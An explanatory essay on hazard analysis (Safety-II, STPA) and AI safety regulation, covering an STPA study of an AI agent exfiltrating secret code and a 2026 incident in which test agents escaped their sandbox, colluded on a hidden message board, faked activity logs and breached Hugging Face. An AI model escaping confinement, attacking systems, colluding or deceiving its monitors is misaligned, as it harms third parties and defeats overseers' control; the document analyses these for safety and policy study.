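*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), written for health care, defines the usual approach, Safety-I, as making sure that as few things as possible go wrong. Under this approach, if an operation fails once in 10,000 times, managers investigate the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. The paper proposes Safety-II, which means making sure that as many things as possible go right.

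They argue that work succeeds largely because people adjust it to the conditions they find. Staff in an emergency department cannot follow a fixed plan, because they don't know who will arrive or which beds will be free. Such adjustments occasionally contribute to an accident. A manager who sees only the accident may forbid the adjustment and make the work less safe.

They also point out that a perfectly safe system would have no adverse events and therefore nothing to measure. Suppose two wards each treat 300 patients without a serious medication error. For both wards, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But the first ward never ran short of a drug, while the second ran short ten times and its nurses found a safe substitute each time. The second ward has shown that it can cope with a shortage, and we don't know whether the first can.

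This is a good argument for watching ordinary work. It is less clear what a safety manager should do afterwards. Hollnagel and colleagues recommend looking at frequent events as well as severe ones, helping people with their everyday work, and preserving their ability to respond to surprises. These are reasonable aims, but checking whether a hospital has met them is harder than checking whether it has capped its air outlets.

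### Leveson's criticism of Hollnagel

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that "Safety-I" has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She develops this criticism in a longer paper on health care, *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), arguing that it is wrong to describe Safety-I as mainly reactive because almost every industry tries to prevent accidents before they happen. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak.

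She also finds "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant may meet its daily production quota while polluting the surrounding area. Making more things go right therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number that go wrong, and sometimes increases it.

Her third objection is that success can mislead people. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, treated patients hundreds of times before a design flaw caused a massive overdose. In another case, a nurse had never given patients a particular drug before one type of surgery, and none had suffered. The hospital then introduced a new procedure that required the drug, but nobody told the nurse. The doctor was unsure who was responsible for giving it, and everyone assumed that someone else was doing so. The omission happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

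The first two objections are largely right. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves include risk assessment and hazard removal in Safety-I, so calling it reactive is odd. The third is less convincing, because they want to know how people achieve good outcomes and don't propose treating those outcomes as proof that the work was safe. Someone who had watched a few ordinary handovers at that hospital might have noticed that nobody checked who was giving which drugs.

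Hollnagel and colleagues had also answered part of the criticism in advance, writing that many existing methods could stay in use and that the two approaches should be combined. But they listed STAMP among the older models for reasoning backwards from an accident to its causes, a classification Leveson would be unlikely to accept.

The deeper disagreement is about how much designers can foresee. According to *Safe by design* (2020), a blog post comparing the two positions, Leveson thinks designers have not done their job if safety depends on people adapting. Researchers in resilience engineering, Hollnagel's tradition, reply that a design is always incomplete and somebody has to fill the gaps. Provan, Woods and colleagues describe the choice in *Safety II professionals* as one between centralised control and "guided adaptability".

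In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Leveson wants engineers to keep people in a system because people can handle unexpected events, but she insists that the design must give them the information and time to do so. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island and the portable pumps they bought after Fukushima both help people adapt, and engineers had to design them.

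### STPA on an aircraft's brakes

In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system did not keep it within safe limits. A failed part is only one possible reason. Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a person, a computer or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", which is its information or beliefs about the state of the process. The lander's process model recorded a landing that had not happened.

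Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method built on this idea. Leveson and Thomas explain it using an airliner's automatic wheel brakes.

The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they will not accept. For the airliner, these include death or injury and damage to the aircraft. The analyst then names the hazardous states that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. One such state is being too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if the aircraft slows too little after landing, or if it slows down during take-off after passing V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer try to stop.

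The analyst turns each hazardous state into a constraint by stating its opposite. For example, the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time of landing, and the brakes must not slow it after V1 during take-off. The engineers may not yet have decided what kind of brakes to use.

Next the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The pilots switch the automatic brake unit on and set it, and the unit commands the brakes. It receives the wheel speeds and a signal that weight is on the wheels. The pilots receive reports of faults, and can switch off the unit and brake by hand. The diagram may already reveal a problem, such as that a pilot is responsible for noticing a fault but has no instrument that shows it.

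The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the unit's command to brake.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The unit doesn't give it | No braking after landing, although the pilots have switched the unit on |
| The unit gives it | Braking during a normal take-off |
| The unit gives it at the wrong time | Braking starts too late after touchdown |
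| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

These four questions serve much the same purpose as the guide words in HAZOP, but the analyst applies them to commands instead of to the flow in a pipe. They would have helped the Tupolev's designers, who had clearly considered reversers that deploy in the air. With STPA, they would also have had to consider reversers that don't deploy on the ground.

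Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The unit might brake during a normal take-off because its process model wrongly represents the aircraft as landing. The weight-on-wheels signal is the same in both cases, since an aircraft on its take-off run also has weight on its wheels. The unit also has to brake if the pilots abandon a take-off, which it can detect from the throttle position, so a false throttle reading could make a normal take-off look like an abandoned one. The engineers might respond by requiring a second signal before the unit can brake at high speed.

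The analyst must also ask why the brakes might not respond to a correct command. The possible causes include the ordinary failures that analysts look for with older methods, such as a hydraulic leak.

### A shorter list at the start

STPA still begins with a list, but a short one. The handbook gives eight examples of losses across several industries, and advises analysts to group their hazards if they have more than about seven to ten. Short lists are easier to review, and omissions are easier to notice.

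The list becomes long again at the lower levels of the analysis. A system with 30 commands requires 120 answers to the four questions, many of them covering several circumstances, and each unsafe command can have several causes. But the analyst can trace every entry back to a hazard and a loss, so it's clear why the entry is there.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four ways a command can be unsafe are provably complete, but that claim does not cover the rest of the analysis. An analyst can still leave out a loss, a controller or a circumstance in which braking is dangerous. Someone analysing the Mars lander would easily have listed "engines stop too early", but would still have needed to learn that unfolding the legs produced a false signal.

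The analyst also assumes the worst conditions and gives no credit for existing safeguards. This removes the need to estimate frequencies, which caused reactor analysts so much trouble. But a manager with 200 unsafe commands and money to fix 50 of them has little to choose by except how serious the resulting losses would be.

### Comparisons with older methods

There is good reason to hope that STPA finds more causes than the older methods. Suokas and Pyy had judged those methods much weaker at finding causes in management and information flow than at finding physical causes, and STPA requires the analyst to include managers and the information they receive in a diagram.

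Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has done better than traditional methods in every evaluation, finding all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, they are the method's main promoters, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. Leveson has since been more cautious, writing that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, that the published ones have weaknesses, and that the STPA teams in them were often inexperienced.

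The comparison she considers best is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant, which Thomas appears to have co-written. Engineers carried out a HAZOP on the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before startup. After an incident they had not foreseen, a second team analysed the same system with STPA. Leveson reports that the second team knew nothing about the incident and had only the design information available before startup.

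| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| When the team did it | Before the plant started up | After the incident |
| Team | Many experts who knew the system in detail | Less than half the size, and less familiar with the system |
| Time allocated | Full study | Less than half |
| Anticipated the incident? | No | Yes |

The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a seal gas supply when another part of the plant tripped, an omission that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team identified the problem and a remedy. It also found missing logic in the automatic controls, gaps in training and commands that could conflict. If the STPA team had less than half as many members and they worked less than half as long, its analysis took less than a quarter of the HAZOP team's labour.

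This is an impressive result for one plant, but the comparison favoured STPA. The researchers chose a system in which HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that incident. A fair test would also include plants where a team had used STPA first and an accident happened anyway. Leveson doesn't say how many hazards appeared on both lists or whether the HAZOP team found any that the STPA team missed. Those figures are needed to estimate how many hazards both teams missed, as researchers did for the British military vehicle.

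Google has also tried using STPA to make its online services more reliable. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. In their 2021 account, Falzone and Thomas concluded that earlier knowledge of the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. They made this estimate in hindsight, and Google did not have a second team try another method for the same amount of time.

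Thomas co-wrote the handbook and the Google report, and apparently the fertiliser study too. Such overlap is common with a new method because few other people know how to use it well, but it makes independent trials more valuable. Leveson herself calls for more comparisons, including of cost and of how well analysts can apply the method once trained.

### STPA applied to AI

AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found no systematic method in these frameworks and tried STPA to see what it would add.

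He started from a safety case outline that Korbak and colleagues published earlier in 2025. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and the danger is that the agent will send the code to someone outside the company.

Mylius listed six losses:

- the company's intellectual property;
- productive research;
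- its reputation;
- money;
- compliance with the law or with its agreements;
- its ability to operate.

All six are losses to the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses, such as harm to national security. An analyst who works for the company and asks only the company in this first step may never look for ways an agent could hurt the public.

He took 18 hazards from an existing threat analysis and published four of them. The agent might send sensitive data to outsiders, set up unauthorised communication channels, hide data in harmless-looking output, or install a back door in the company's systems. He traced only the first to its causes.

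These hazards don't quite follow the handbook, which recommends listing fewer and advises against naming a component. Each of the four names the agent, and they read more like a conventional list of adverse events. "Sensitive data is outside the company's control" would be closer to the handbook's idea of a hazardous state, and would also cover an employee who copies the code onto a memory stick.

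The causes are the most useful part of the analysis. Mylius sorted his examples into five kinds.

| Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Human | The agent persuades a reviewer that harmful work is trustworthy |
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown |
| Operational | Pressure for quick research results conflicts with security rules |
| Technical | A software bug makes a safeguard ineffective |
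| Feedback | Nobody checks that the safeguard worked |

A test of the AI model alone would probably not reveal the second or third cause. Both resemble causes of earlier accidents, such as the hurry to restart at Flixborough and the ignored audits at Texas City.

Mylius does not claim to have shown that STPA is better than other systematic methods, which he says might have found the same causes. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their outline to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test. Mylius also did not analyse a real company's system. He recommends that a developer do so by choosing one threat, assigning one or two people to it, and comparing their findings with those from its current methods.

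Other researchers have applied STPA to AI. Mylius cites Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who used case studies of narrow-purpose AI systems to show how unsafe commands could lead to losses. He also cites Dobbe (2022) and Koessler and Schuett (2023), who argued for using the method on AI.

Mylius expects developers to object that the method is slow, expensive and subjective, and that they have nobody who knows how to use it. He thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn it in a few weeks. The larger demand may be on other people's time, because the analyst has to question many of them to find out how the system really works. The handbook suggests that beginners confuse hazards with their causes and sometimes struggle to decide who controls whom.

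The last problem is harder with an AI agent than with a brake. Unlike a faulty wheel-speed sensor, an agent may be able to persuade the person who is supposed to control it, through the same reports that serve as feedback. STPA can include this, since the analyst looks for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, but only if somebody thinks to treat the feedback as possibly dishonest.

Developers of AI agents also have less control over the remedy than aircraft engineers do. Engineers can require that a brake unit not act during take-off, then design and test the unit to meet that requirement. Developers can forbid an agent to send out secret code, but they can't program a language model to obey the rule in the same direct way. Mylius therefore applies STPA to the people and software around the model and leaves its inner workings to other research.

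He suggests that language models could eventually do part of the analysis, because STPA divides the work into small, well-defined questions. He also cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who would treat AI-written safety arguments as experimental until further research shows they are valid. A model might well fill in the four columns for hundreds of commands faster than any team. But if it fails to detect a danger in its own behaviour, it may also leave that danger out of the table.

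## What AI developers and lawmakers have listed, 2023 to 2026

AI developers started publishing lists of dangers in September 2023, when Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own frameworks, and in 2025 California made such documents compulsory for the largest developers. An entry may describe an ability of the model, a catastrophe the model could help cause, or an incident the developer must report. Which kind of entry people were reading mattered a great deal in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company.

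### Abilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. The first one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned safeguards at this threshold include programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

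Anthropic has three other thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second if it has enough autonomy, and enough access to sensitive assets, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. It reaches the third if it can automate research in a field such as AI itself.

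Anthropic has tried to make the research threshold measurable. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9. At double speed, the gain in one year would be

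$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

An 18-fold gain might look like a doubling, but it would be only about 1.3 times the normal speed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. As OpenAI restated it in August 2026, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, when someone gives it no more than a general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on hardened (well-defended) targets and carry it out from start to finish. It also reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

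Testing a model against these descriptions is difficult. A reactor designer must show that the fuel cladding stays below 2,200 °F, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

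Simpler parts of the testing have gone wrong too. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Its policy also called for a safety margin in case models improved between tests, but the evaluations in one field could not establish that margin.

### Catastrophes

Meta's framework of February 2025 starts with the outcomes to prevent. One is an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a company network defended according to best practice. Meta then works out how a model might cause this, much as an analyst works backwards from the top event of a fault tree. The listed outcome can stay the same while models and methods of attack change.

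California's SB 53 also names outcomes. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to either of these losses in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- damage to property, or loss of it, worth more than $1 billion.

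In that incident, the model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that a fall in share prices does not count as lost property.

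The list of three acts narrows the definition considerably. Suppose a hospital group follows a model's wrong advice about a drug and 60 patients die. The deaths exceed the limit, but the risk of such an accident is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, because nobody made a weapon and the model neither committed a listed crime nor evaded anyone's control.

An earlier version of the bill set the limit at more than 100 deaths, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic uses the same phrase for much larger harms, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in separate documents. An accident that injures 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under the Act but not under Anthropic's policy.

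The Act leaves the list of abilities to the developers. Any developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow that framework. European chemical law divides the work between lawmakers and manufacturers in a similar way.

### Incidents

SB 53 has a separate definition for what developers must report. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

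1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

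Only the last entry can apply before anyone has come to harm. (For its rules on whistleblowers, the same Act uses a wider definition. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that stolen weights count there even if the only result is damage to property.)

The developer must report a qualifying incident to the state within 15 days, and must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report to the state needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year.

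New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that it defined harm differently from California's law. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two laws now define a critical safety incident the same way, but New York will give developers 72 hours to report one, instead of California's 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

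The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, adds cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for reporting each kind of incident.

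| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that reasonably suspects its model caused the harm must report it without waiting for an investigation to end. The first report must describe the chain of events, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, as with the American hospital list, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

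The code also specifies four systemic risks that every developer who signs it must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials much easier or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical systems.
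- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, the developer must set measurable tiers based mainly on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

### How entries come and go

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability until 15 April 2025, when it dropped the category and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Its four categories are the same as those in the European code,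 which suggests that OpenAI brought the subject back because of the code and had not changed its mind about persuasion.

Google DeepMind went in the other direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times. On 31 March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

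The most important change was to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. That may well be true, but the change makes the thresholds weaker than a design basis, under which an electricity company must provide emergency cooling even if a competitor doesn't.

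California's list is harder to change. Each year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to obey the law. The required review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so an update may bring a developer under the law while the list of reportable incidents stays as it was in 2025.

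Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to copying this arrangement in federal law. The group notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, which gives it many chances to correct a definition. Congress passes far fewer, so the group wants federal agencies to have the power to set and revise standards.

### The longer catalogues

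Researchers have compiled much longer lists. The first version of MIT's AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier lists and sorted them into 23 groups, including discrimination, fraud, pollution and loss of privacy. The earlier lists covered, on average, about a third of the groups. The teams of hospital staff who examined the same two antibiotics found a similar share of each other's hazards.

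The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, collects cases where AI systems caused harm or nearly did, but it imposes no duties on anyone. It relies largely on news reports, so it can include a false arrest or a fraud that nobody predicted, but it misses incidents that companies keep private.

The European code combines a short list of four specified risks with a longer list of 14 abilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that could be sources of risk. It asks developers to use the longer list when looking for further dangers, rather like the guide words in a HAZOP. One of the tendencies is "colluding" with other AI systems, which agents at OpenAI did on a large scale a year later.

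### Agents that left their test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

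The table applies the definitions to this breach. Anthropic's and Meta's thresholds apply only to their own models, but they show how other developers might have classified it.

| Entry | Does the breach fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: unauthorised access to weights | No | It requires death or bodily injury |
| SB 53: catastrophic harm | No | Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion |
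| SB 53: loss of control | No | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody died or suffered an injury |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | Possibly | It depends on three disputed conditions |
| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | The law was not yet in force |
| European code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | The agents attacked another company's systems |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Unclear | The agents planned and carried out a whole attack, but one success doesn't show what they could do to hardened targets generally |
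| Anthropic: sabotage | Unclear | The agents had autonomy, but the entry also requires heavy reliance on the model and extensive access to sensitive assets |
| Meta: takeover of a company's network | Close | It depends on how far the agents got and how well Hugging Face had defended itself |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the three conditions in the entry on deception. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but at the time nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" arguably did not apply, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking on set tasks. A material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

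Evidence on the first condition came later, in an August report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services had already told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

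KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the Act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The Act's exception is narrower than that. It applies only to the fourth entry, and only to tests meant to produce the deception itself. The exception fits another case in the article much better. In April 2026 a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from its isolated test system and send a message. Mythos did so, then reached the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. Even in that case, lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to elicit the second step.

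Arnold and Llerena object that a developer can't know whether these conditions apply until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They want developers to report thefts of weights and losses of control even if nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Since the required report is only a few lines long, a wider list would add little work.

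Requiring an injury also makes reporting depend on luck. If one escape in 1,000 injures somebody, there is about a 90% chance that 100 escapes will injure nobody, in which case the state might receive no reports under the entry on loss of control. The American hospital list avoids this problem for wrong-patient surgery, which counts even if the patient is unharmed.

The same gap exists for data breaches. If an agent read thousands of patients' health records without permission but changed nothing, SB 53 would probably not require a report, because no one would suffer a bodily injury and the agent might not have deceived its developer. The European code might require the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days or an infringement of privacy rights within 15 days.

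### What OpenAI reported, and what changed

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. If the European deadline applied and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement by 21 July, a first report was due by 26 July. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that enforcement of the European law had not yet begun.

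Five days is fairly quick for a disclosure, but OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They had agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. In a separate incident in May, agents hijacked a German website, and Reuters did not connect OpenAI to it until September. SB 53 had not required a report of that incident either.

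OpenAI changed its own rules first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra had no part in the breach, but OpenAI later confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

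OpenAI also said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. This measure guards against a specific failure, and it would be useful whichever capability threshold the model had reached.

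California's attorney general opened an investigation. In late August, OpenAI publicly asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). Two years earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower SB 53, saying it is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

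### Short lists and the events they leave out

Keeping a list short has practical advantages. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk. At that rate, one team working through the code's four specified risks in turn would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks. Covering all 23 groups in MIT's catalogue would take 460, or nearly two years, and developers now release new models every few months. A short list also lets a developer assign a team, a test and a set of safeguards to each entry, and lets outsiders check whether it has done so.

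But a short list doesn't guarantee clear duties. OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability, and one sentence in it led to a dispute in February 2026. Safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown that ability. In July, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition too.

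A more basic objection is that an ability is not an event. A model can stay above a threshold for years without hurting anyone. Models below the threshold can still be involved in incidents, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, as High rather than Critical. Skill at finding software flaws also helps the people who fix them. In hazard analysis, a dangerous ability is at most part of a hazard, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and whether anyone is monitoring it.

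Developers can reply that they can't wait to learn from events of this size, such as a series of biological attacks, and that they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. This is a strong argument for having thresholds. Chemical regulators similarly use the quantity of a dangerous substance to decide which sites need the strictest precautions. But once a site passes that quantity, the manufacturer still has to work out which specific accidents could happen there, such as a burst pipe.

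Under the European code, developers must identify risks and then write scenarios for each one. A scenario for loss of control might be that agents in a hacking test reach the internet through the service that fetches their software, and attack another company. An engineer who read that before the test could have cut off the service, watched its traffic or set an alarm on it.

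## AI harms that have no single event, 2019 to 2026

Some of the harm that people fear from AI doesn't happen at any single moment. An engineer can write a scenario about agents escaping from a test because at some moment they reach the internet. But suppose people who talk to a chatbot every evening see their friends a little less often, and slightly more of them become depressed than otherwise would. Nobody could say on which evening the harm began. A lost job or a divorce may have contributed to any one case, and depression was common long before chatbots existed.

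This harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people, causes or years that no single event marks it. It has no clear start, has many causes, and becomes visible only when somebody compares rates across large groups. Severe pressure ulcers also develop slowly, but they are not diffuse. Hospitals can list them because a nurse can examine each one on a particular patient. There is nothing comparable to examine in the chatbot users, so developers have nothing to report under a law that requires them to report incidents.

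### From structural risk to gradual disempowerment

In 2019, writers on AI usually divided its risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They gave the example of Europe's railways in 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped to start the First World War.

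Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have remained if one person had behaved differently. If so, the cause is structural: it lies in the incentives and surroundings people face. They write that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. AI might make war more likely by helping a country find its rival's missile submarines. The rival would fear losing its ability to retaliate and so have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

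The 2019 argument also draws on the case of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. These causes are structural, but the collision was a single event, and any sensible list of events to prevent for self-driving cars would include it. The argument is therefore mainly about causes. Later writers extended it to harms that might produce no event at all, or none until it was too late.

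Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, small disturbances spread through connected systems such as markets, politics and the armed forces. They amplify one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a modest shock pushes society past a threshold into permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fabricated videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

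This scenario ends in an event, but listing that event would help little, because many other small shocks could have had the same effect. Knowing how close society was to the threshold would be more useful. Kasirzadeh says setting thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without the final shock. Their argument has six steps:

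1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
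5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to lobby for weaker regulation.
6. If the systems all drift away from human interests together, people may lose the power to influence what happens, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

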